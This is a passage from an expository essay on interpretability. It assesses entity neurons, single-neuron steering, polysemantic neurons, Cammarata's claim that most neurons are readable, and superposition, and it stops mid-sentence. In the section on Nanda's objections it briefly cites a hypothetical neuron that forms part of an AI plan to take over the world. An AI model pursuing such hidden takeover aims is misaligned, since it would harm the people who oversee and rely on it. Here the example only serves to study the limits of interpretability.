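Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close together by chance. A neuron with a mean *z* of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, but a neuron with a mean of only 4 scores 160 if its two values happen to give a standard deviation of 0.1. Some of the candidates may therefore be poor ones, so the results of changing them matter more than their scores.

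### Suppressing and activating an entity neuron

To test necessity, Yona and colleagues multiplied each candidate neuron's activation by negative factors down to −3. For the Obama neuron, number 10941 in layer 2, this lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing 131 of the 200 neurons, one at a time, clearly damaged recall of the neuron's own entity and left the model working.

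Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a harsher intervention than removing the neuron. If the activation is 10, zero ablation changes it by 10, but a factor of −3 changes it by 40, so the neuron adds three times its usual vector in the opposite direction. A model that could manage without the neuron might still fail under this larger change. The result shows that recall is sensitive to this neuron in particular, but necessity in the ordinary sense would require the same damage at a factor of 0.

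To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of X, they set the model's internal state in the candidate neuron's layer to its average over many entities. Then they activated the neuron and checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

With the real names in place, the model passed this check on 109 of 262 questions. On those 109, activating the correct neuron recovered the answer 63.3% of the time. Activating a neuron belonging to another entity recovered it 1.8% of the time, as did the average state alone. Adding more neurons hardly helped, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 with several.

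According to the abstract, a single neuron is often enough "once the context is initialized". This condition is important because the average state already encodes that X is an entity of some kind, and the question specifies which fact to look for. The neuron only has to supply *which* entity it is, and the rest of the model still has to find the name of Obama's wife. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to factual circuits that are themselves distributed. On this reading, their result is compatible with Niu and colleagues' objection to the idea that neurons store facts.

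For each entity, the researchers tried nine intervention strengths and reported the best one. The highest moved the neuron's activation 200 times as far from its average as the real name in a prompt does. They acknowledge that choosing the strength this way makes the results look better than a fixed strength would. The comparison with the wrong neurons is fair only if the strength was chosen the same way for those neurons.

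### Which entities have a neuron?

The suppression test worked for 26 of 48 people, 56 of 82 places, 4 of 6 organisations and 45 of 64 other entities, many of them films. Yona and colleagues report better coverage for popular entities, and Obama, Paris and Texas passed, but George Washington, China and California did not. For 74 of the original 200 entities (37%), a single neuron passed the suppression test and, when activated, also restored a good part of the answer's usual probability and beat the controls.

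The list of neurons also raises doubt about how specific they are. It gives the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, and both names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than to what it refers to. A good test would be to suppress the Madrid neuron and ask the model about the club.

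Some other results are hard to explain that way. The search found the same neuron for "FBI" and for the agency's full name, the same neuron for Paris in several scripts, and the Obama neuron for most misspellings of his name. Some of these neurons probably identify an entity under different names, while others mainly identify a word.

The finding is very stable under further training of the same model. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, the search picked the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. The finding holds up much less well in models from other companies and institutes. The table gives the number of entities that passed each test when the researchers repeated the whole search in each model, allowing up to five neurons in the second test.

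| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Also passed activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, which comes closest to Qwen, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the control entity, so the effect was less specific there.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. So a neuron's number and role are usually specific to one trained model. But this can't explain the difference between Qwen and Llama in the table, because a new search in Llama would have found its own Obama neuron wherever it was. Either Llama represents most entities less compactly, or this search method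 works better on Qwen.

### What activating a neuron proves

In the most striking demonstrations, a researcher raises a neuron's activation and the model's behaviour changes. If *v* is the neuron's output vector, raising the activation by Δ*a* adds Δ*a*·*v* to the residual stream, regardless of the neuron's input weights. Adding the same vector without touching the neuron would have the same effect on the model. So the experiment tests *v*, but it doesn't show that the network ever uses the neuron for the behaviour, since the neuron might be inactive in every normal conversation where the behaviour occurs.

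Multiplying the neuron's existing activation is more informative, because an inactive neuron stays at zero whatever the factor. When Arora and colleagues scaled neuron 8079, the scaling could have an effect only if the neuron was already active on the questions about capitals.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, used the additive method to try to make a chatbot character called Sam sound emotionally distant. They first tested four neurons from a public catalogue of single-neuron effects, but none produced that style. The "Partner" neuron made Sam insert the word "partner", and another neuron produced repetitive nonsense.

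They then wrote eight pairs of replies, each with one guarded and one eager version, looked for neurons whose activations differed between the two, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. At its usual strength, the intervention adds a vector 30% as long as a typical stream vector in that layer. Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which intervention had produced them.

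| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

Neuron 7515 had the largest effect, but every random neuron also made Sam more distant according to every rater. For each rater, the strongest random neuron produced between 38% and 48% of neuron 7515's effect, so some of the apparent coldness may come from pushing the model hard in almost any direction. Without random controls, a researcher would have credited all of it to neuron 7515.

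Three random neurons are also too few to show that neuron 7515 is unusual. If 10% of the layer's 9,216 neurons could make Sam just as distant, three random picks would still miss all of them 73% of the time (0.9³). A researcher would need to test about 29 random neurons, and find weaker effects in all of them, to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold. And if hundreds of neurons can trigger a behaviour, triggering it with one of them is no reason to credit that neuron in particular.

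A better reason to credit neuron 7515 is that its effect followed the sign of the intervention. Chawla and Dhiman switched the intervention between positive and negative values during a conversation, which should have made Sam alternate between distant and warm. The replies moved in the planned direction on 18 to 21 of the 24 switches, depending on the rater, and in the opposite direction on one or two. With a random neuron, they moved in the planned direction on 7 to 9 switches and in the opposite direction on 7 to 12. A general disturbance wouldn't follow the sign this way. However, the "warm" replies scored about the same as replies with no intervention, which were already near the bottom of the scale, so there is little evidence that the neuron can add warmth.

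The neuron isn't very specific to social distance either. When the researchers asked Sam for 9 times 6, the unmodified model answered correctly in all three trials. With neuron 7515 turned up, it answered correctly in one of three, and in some trials Sam refused with "Who cares about math". The effect also depended heavily on context. Without the character prompt, the same intervention lowered rated warmth on ordinary requests for help only from 3.28 to 3.06.

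*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple of a chosen vector on every input. The study compared this with a method in which the multiple depends on the context, and tested both methods with random vectors and with a vector that changes only the first coordinate at each layer. The study calls this coordinate a neuron, but picked it only because it comes first. These arbitrary vectors rarely steered the model successfully when the multiple was fixed, but could do so when it depended on the context.

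Nobody would credit the first coordinate with the behaviours it can be made to produce in this way, because the method that sets the strengths must be supplying much of the relevant information. The same worry applies, to a lesser degree, whenever researchers tune the strength separately for each case, as Yona and colleagues did for each entity. One tuned number per entity can't contain the name of Obama's wife, so the tuning alone doesn't explain their result, but a fixed strength would make the neuron's own contribution much clearer.

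Even a specific and repeatable effect needn't explain normal behaviour, as neuron 8172 and the number 17 showed.

### What a claim about one neuron has to state

The evidence in these cases supports claims of roughly this form: in this model, on these prompts, changing this neuron's activation from *a* to *a′* changes this measure by *x*, compared with *y* for control neurons. The claim also has to include what the experimenters left in place. The table gives these details for three of the neurons.

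| Neuron | Supported claim | What stayed in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 892 in GPT-2 Large | Restoring its activation recovers half the difference in log-odds between "an" and "a" | The lemon prompt and the other activations in layer 31 and earlier layers |
| 10941 in Qwen2.5-7B | Multiplying its activation by −3 removes most recall of facts about Obama and hardly affects Trump | The prompt with the name in it, and the other neurons in the layer |
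| 7515 in Qwen3.5-4B | Adding a fixed amount raises rated distance by 1.5 to 1.8 points, against at most 0.9 for three random neurons | The character prompt, and the model's weights |

Later layers could respond in all three experiments, so the measured effects are total effects. None of the claims is that the neuron produces the behaviour by itself, and only the second is about what happens when its normal contribution is missing.

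"The 'an' neuron" is a reasonable short name for neuron 892 as long as it is understood as shorthand for the longer claim. To justify a stronger claim, a researcher could ablate the neuron at each of the 1,500 places where GPT-2 Large predicts "an" and count how often the prediction changes. Ablating the other neurons whose output weights favour "an", with neuron 892 intact and with it ablated too, would then show whether they can replace it.

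## Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons respond to several things, although a name such as "the 'an' neuron" suggests that a neuron has one main role. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input that appear unrelated. If such a neuron stands for nothing in particular, it is hard to see how anyone could attribute a particular behaviour to it.

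### Telling polysemantic neurons from similar cases

Two other types of neuron are easy to confuse with polysemantic ones. A conjunction detector responds only when several things occur together. A shared-property detector responds to something that different things have in common, such as a pointed outline. The table shows how an idealised neuron of each type would respond to four pictures.

| Type of neuron | Cat | Car | Cat on a car | V-shaped flame |
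| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polysemantic (cats and cars) | On | On | On | Off |
| Conjunction detector (cat with car) | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Shared-property detector (pointed outline) | On | On | On | On |

A researcher who tested only cats and cars could not tell the polysemantic neuron from the one that detects pointed outlines. Only the outline detector responds to the flame, which is pointed but is neither a cat nor a car.

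In language models, a mixed response can also come from a word with several senses. A neuron that responds only to the word "bank" will be active in texts about rivers and texts about money. Replacing "bank" with "shore" or "lender" would show whether the neuron responds to the word or to the topics.

Polysemanticity is also different from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that superposition across neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but not vice versa. Suppose that *d* measures how strongly a picture suggests a dog and *b* how strongly it suggests a boat. If one neuron's activation is *d* + *b* and another's is *d* − *b*, both neurons respond to dogs and to boats. This isn't superposition, because there are only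 two features for two neurons, and we can recover *d* exactly by adding the activations and halving the result.

### An argument against crediting single neurons

Polysemanticity seems to threaten the unit-level account, on which single neurons deserve the credit for behaviours. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.
2. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs has no single function.
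3. A neuron deserves credit for a behaviour only if it has a single function.
4. So there are many neurons that deserve no credit for any behaviour.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. A public dispute over premise 1 began in October 2026. Premises 2 and 3 have separate problems, which would remain even if every neuron were polysemantic.

### Labels that change with the dataset

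Researchers usually judge what a neuron responds to by finding the inputs in a dataset that activate it most. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple thing on one dataset and something different on another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the observations that led researchers to give up on studying neurons.

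Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on legal contracts, 8 on recipes and close to 0 on everything else. In a collection of cookbooks, the examples that activate it most strongly would all be recipes, so a researcher would label it a recipe neuron. In a large enough collection of court documents, the same neuron would look like a contract neuron.

So a narrow dataset can make a neuron look as if it has one meaning, which supports premise 1. But the two labels could be partial descriptions of one property. Contracts and recipes both list what someone must do, and a neuron that detects lists of instructions would respond to both. Finding a second kind of input that activates a neuron therefore doesn't settle whether the neuron is polysemantic.

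### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In an essay dated 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that researchers made this mistake with the neuron for cats and cars, the field's best-known evidence of polysemanticity. He presents the essay as an informal "working hypothesis". Cammarata had helped make the neuron famous in the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote with Chris Olah.

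He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, explains how the older tools could have hidden this. Researchers used an algorithm that builds an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.

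Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the way real pictures activate the neuron, and also looked for what inhibits it most. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activated the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibited it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train among the things that activate it.

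The flames and pool tables are good evidence, because a neuron that responded only to cats and cars wouldn't respond to them. But they don't show that the neuron detects only the V shape. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

One could measure how much the shape explains by showing the network plain V shapes of the same size. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 for a cat and 9 for a car. If a plain V gives 9, the shape accounts for nearly the whole response. If it gives 3, the shape may explain why the same neuron came to respond to both cats and cars, but most of the response to a cat comes from something else about cats.

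*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. This was the original illustration of superposition, and the idea was that later neurons could recover the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says nothing in the network does this. He says his team traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Their output then feeds into the recognition of both cars and dogs.

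This evidence is more useful than the V shape because it concerns what later neurons do with the signal. It still comes from only one circuit, though Cammarata points out that *Zoom In* also had only one, and he knows of no second published example.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* analysed InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform responses. This doesn't show that those neurons had combined unrelated things, because one could also split a V-shape detector into a feature for pointed cats and a feature for pointed cars.

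### Recursive generalization

If neurons don't combine things arbitrarily, something else must explain why so many look mixed. Cammarata attributes much of this to poor tools and design flaws in older networks. He attributes most of the rest to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

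In another language model, he found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and some web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. thezvi, a newsletter that quotes long passages of the essay, reports that he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

Under superposition, a network combines unrelated things because it has run out of neurons, so a smaller network should have more arbitrary mixtures. Under recursive generalization, a smaller network should have broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader categories in the small ones.

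He also reports that improving the network's design made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The number of neurons and the training data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the original neurons were so hard to interpret. However, "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and the result concerns one kind of image network.

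The weak point of recursive generalization is that a long enough chain can connect almost anything. 高 describes a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone could probably invent a similar path from broccoli to bicycles. A fair test would ask people to explain a mix of real and fake neurons without telling them which is which. Each fake neuron would combine the responses of two unrelated neurons. If people explained the fake neurons just as easily, their explanations of the real ones would be weak evidence.

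Recordings from training are harder to dismiss, because responses that form a chain should appear in a predictable order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and has found this pattern wherever he has looked. Even so, a neuron's history doesn't determine what it does now. Suppressing the "iy" neuron to change a model's spelling might also affect what the model writes about home repairs.

### Comparing 1.7% with 90%

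The essay's most widely quoted result is an estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The audit separately counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity, called "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

News reports compared this with a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, which uses the same model as the 2023 project.

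| Model | Year | Unit and standard | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that were interpretable on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with just one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

As thezvi notes, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Comparing the two figures for GPT-2 XL removes the difference between models, but the tools and the standard also changed. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of only about 4 percentage points either way.

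Counting poles rather than neurons also makes single jobs more common. A neuron that responded to cats at its positive end and to tax law at its negative end would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and the two ends of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at both ends. Dividing a language model's neurons by sign is still sensible, because positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions.

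The figure also depends on how weak an activation the researcher will count. Cammarata describes a Trump neuron whose weaker activations include MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he judged that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these scores as precise.

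Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because its business is understanding neural networks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. The estimates could still be right, but they rest on many judgements by Goodfire employees, so an audit by outsiders using a standard fixed in advance would be much stronger evidence.

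### Nanda's objections

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay's standard for saying a neuron has one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Some of this disagreement is about words. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Another researcher could accept all the same observations and still call the neuron polysemantic.

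Knowing that "diy" and "do it yourself" are related may be enough for someone studying how training shaped the network. But predicting which texts will activate the neuron requires a description that covers both, and "responds to iy" would miss "do it yourself". Nanda's stricter standard seems right for that purpose.

Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the labels. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately odd example in which the labels would give no warning of danger: a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks.

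This is the same interaction problem as in the network that multiplies A by B. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and an effect may depend on more than two neurons, so nobody can check every combination. But Nanda's point is a weaker objection to a claim about one measured effect on stated prompts, because that claim can be true even if the neuron has other effects.

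Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that two other critics went further. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. His estimate doesn't contradict the 90%, because one can know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how they work together.

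### Neurons with several modes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They concede that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what we count as one concept, so they classify a neuron's activations by what those activations do in the network.

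For each neuron, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They then group cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that causes nearly all of their effect. Others have a few modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

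A rare mode can have little effect overall and still matter on particular prompts. If the Colorado neuron is in its tornado mode 1% of the time, a description that ignores tornadoes will be right 99% of the time, but it will fail on the texts where someone might want to explain what the model says about tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks on every run. The prediction error (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) rose by only 2.9%. If the error had been 2.00, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6% on a typical prompt. This is a small loss for such a large deletion, but uncommon behaviours could be seriously damaged without changing the average much.

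They report that neurons have most of their influence when the activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This seems to contradict Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's effect. Both findings could be true, because their thresholds for "high" may be very different. The top 3% of 10 billion tokens is 300 million tokens, whereas a person who labels a neuron may look at a few dozen. A label based on those few dozen could easily miss most of what the neuron does within its top 3%.

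The researchers then had language models write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the model misclassifies 5% of passages of each kind. It would flag about 50 inactive passages for every active one, so only about 2% of the passages it flagged would strongly activate the neuron.

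Another test measures the neuron's effect more directly. The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any replacement could have repaired in their test. The description therefore contains much of the information that the rest of the network uses from the neuron. But the test measured damage as a rise in general prediction error, so we can't tell from it which behaviour the neuron supports.

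*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components explained the network more completely, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata blames the design of older networks for much of what makes them confusing, so AlexNet is a poor test of his claims about modern ones. The result does show that premise 1 can hold for some networks and fail for others.

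### Several responses and one effect

A neuron with mixed responses can have a uniform effect, so its mixed responses don't establish the claim in premise 2 that it has no single function.

Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would miss the one thing the two cases have in common.

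A neuron's output vector *v* is fixed, so unrelated inputs that produce the same activation have exactly the same immediate effect. The John neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative.

What a neuron adds could still have several unrelated meanings, since its output vector *v* might align with the vectors for "John" and "butter" at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

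These results, which come from outside Goodfire, are strong evidence against premise 2. But they concern what a neuron contributes on a single occasion. A neuron may contribute one thing when its activation is positive and an unrelated thing when it is negative, but never both at once. The John neuron is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where a neuron can promote a word almost directly. An early neuron's influence passes through many more layers, which can make its final effect vary, as happened with neuron 8172.

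### Credit within one context

If a neuron really has two unrelated functions, premise 3 implies that we should credit it with neither, which is too strict. Of the five criteria for crediting a part, only specificity requires a neuron to affect one behaviour and little else. A neuron can be necessary for a behaviour on one kind of prompt, and contribute a lot to it, whatever it does on other prompts. Burnston makes a similar argument about brain areas.

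So the label "cat" on pictures of cats could be correctly attributed even to a polysemantic neuron, as long as the claim is limited to that context in advance. Polysemanticity rules out the unconditional claim that this is *the cat neuron*, which would predict that removing it does not affect the recognition of cars.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants to change only one of the behaviours, because removing the neuron may damage both. Haider and colleagues (2026) propose separating a neuron's concepts by activation range. If the activation is usually near 2 for cats and near 6 for cars, a researcher could remove the neuron's output only when the activation is between 0 and 4. This would leave the neuron's response to most cars intact.

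This works better when the ranges are farther apart. Suppose the activations for each concept follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages are 2 and 6, a boundary at 4 puts about 2% of each concept's activations on the wrong side. If the averages are 2 and 4, the best boundary is 3, and 16% fall on the wrong side.

The errors get much worse if one concept is more common than the other. If cars are 20 times as common as cats, about 79% of the activations below 3 will come from cars, even though most car activations are above 3. A researcher who intervened in the "cat range" would then mostly change how the network handles cars.

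Separate ranges also don't guarantee separate effects. An activation of 6 adds three times as much of *v* as an activation of 2, in the same direction. The two ranges can have separate effects only if something later in the network responds nonlinearly, such as a neuron that stays off until its input exceeds a threshold. The ranges alone don't show whether such a neuron exists.

### If most neurons are readable

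If Cammarata is right, premise 1 is false for most neurons in modern networks, and the argument from polysemanticity is much weaker. But this would not justify attributing to each neuron the behaviour that its label suggests.

A simple network could have a neuron A for V shapes, a neuron F for fur and a neuron W for wheels, each either 0 or 1. It scores "cat" as A × F and "car" as A × W. Each neuron has one clear meaning, but the effect of removing A depends on the picture. Removing it lowers the "cat" score for a picture of a cat, lowers the "car" score for a picture of a car, and changes neither score for a picture of a flame. Even if we know exactly what A responds to, we can't tell how it affects the answer without looking at F and W.

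Work on facts in language models also shows that a neuron's having a sensible label doesn't establish that the model needs it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. Consistent with this, a search for entity neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had little success.

Readable neurons would make the experiments easier to design, however, because researchers could use a reliable label to decide what to test. For example, someone who believes a neuron detects V shapes could collect pictures of cars with pointed and rounded fronts, ablate the neuron on both, and check whether the "car" score falls only for the pointed ones.

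## Representations spread over many neurons

Suppose one neuron is active for even numbers and another for multiples of five. Each is easy to interpret, but only the two together identify the numbers that end in 0. So a network can represent something that no single neuron represents, even if nearly every neuron is interpretable, as Cammarata believes. On the distributed account, this is normal, and behaviour should be attributed to patterns across neurons.

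### Local and distributed codes

In a 1986 book chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted two ways for a network to represent things. A local code gives each thing its own neuron. A distributed code represents each thing by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many such patterns. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes this as a many-to-many mapping between neurons and concepts.

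Ten on/off neurons can represent ten things with a local code, while a distributed code has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) lists this efficiency among the advantages of learned representations, and notes that their individual elements have no clear meaning. Another drawback is that patterns can blend. If 1100 stands for a cat and 0011 for a dog, the two together give 1111, but so do 1010 and 0101.

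Ablating a neuron in a local code removes the representation of one thing and leaves the others intact. In a distributed code, it alters every pattern that uses the neuron, so the network may become slightly worse at recognising many things without losing any of them.

### Features as directions

Activations in real networks vary continuously, so researchers usually describe a pattern as a direction. If we give each neuron in a layer its own axis, the layer's state on a prompt is a vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature has a direction, and that the layer's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In the special case where a feature has a neuron to itself, its direction runs along that neuron's axis.

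A basis is a set of axes for describing the vector, and the neurons are just one possible choice. For example, turning the axes of the two dog-and-boat neurons (*d* + *b* and *d* − *b*) by 45 degrees gives one axis that measures only dogs and another that measures only boats.

Elhage and colleagues explain why the neuron axes might still be meaningful. If we rotate the vectors that represent words and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, the model behaves exactly as before, so we have no reason to expect any single axis to be meaningful. An MLP, however, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

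*Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on AlexNet by applying random rotations to the 256 units of one layer and measuring how interpretable the resulting axes were. Interpretability fell as the rotation grew, so training had aligned at least some features with units. This is good evidence that units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions, but it leaves open whether they are more interpretable than carefully chosen ones.

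### Three features in two neurons

No rotation can give every feature its own axis if there are more features than neurons. The network can then use superposition, with directions that are not at right angles. Suppose that two neurons represent three features in these directions:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−½, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−½, −√3/2)

All three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, adds the two products, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative total with 0.

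If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the neurons' activations are −0.5 and about 0.87. The readout of feature 2 is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as it should be. The totals for features 1 and 3 are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Three features therefore fit into two neurons without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

The table shows the readout of feature 2 when other features are present too, always with strength 1.

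| Features present | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Readout of feature 2 | After ablating neuron 1 | After ablating neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only 2 | −0.5 and 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

On inputs with feature 2 alone, a researcher would conclude that neuron 2 contributes three quarters of the feature's readout. When feature 3 is also present, neuron 2 contributes nothing, because the two features push it in opposite directions and its activation is 0. Ablating neuron 1 then destroys both features. If feature 1 is present instead of feature 3, ablating neuron 1 improves the readout of feature 2, because it removes feature 1's interference. A neuron's share in representing feature 2 thus depends on which other features are present, even when feature 2's strength and direction stay the same.

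When only feature 2 is present, ablating neuron 2 also does more damage than the drop in that feature's readout suggests. The readouts of features 2 and 3 are then both 0.25, so the later layer can't distinguish which of the two was present.

### When superposition is worth the interference

Interference halves the readouts when two of our features occur together, and if all three do, their vectors cancel and every readout is 0. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three is independently present on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present on half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%.

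Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Without a ReLU, the networks always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, they did the same when the features were always present. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than five, starting by adding features of low importance. At first, they placed pairs of features in exactly opposite directions.

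One neuron can represent such a pair of features if positive activations stand for one and negative activations for the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reading both features from the neuron. As the features get rarer, a readout with a ReLU becomes almost perfect for both, while the best readout without one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

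In these experiments, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and made them sparse. The results prove that superposition can occur, and they explain when it is useful, but the researchers say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

### Is the feature a better thing to credit?

In the two-neuron network, subtracting feature 2's vector from the activations reduces the readout of feature 2 to 0 in every row of the table. The readout falls by 1 when feature 2 is active alone and by 0.5 when another feature is also active, in which case the other feature's readout rises from 0.5 to 1. So feature 2 has the same role in all three cases, although the effect of removing it still depends on context.

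However, we could do this only because we chose the directions ourselves. In a trained network, researchers have to find them first, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation vector **x**, the encoder computes an activation *f* for each feature in its dictionary, using learned weights **w** and an offset *c*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ·**x** + *c*ᵢ)

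The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the features' directions **d**, starting from a constant vector **b**:

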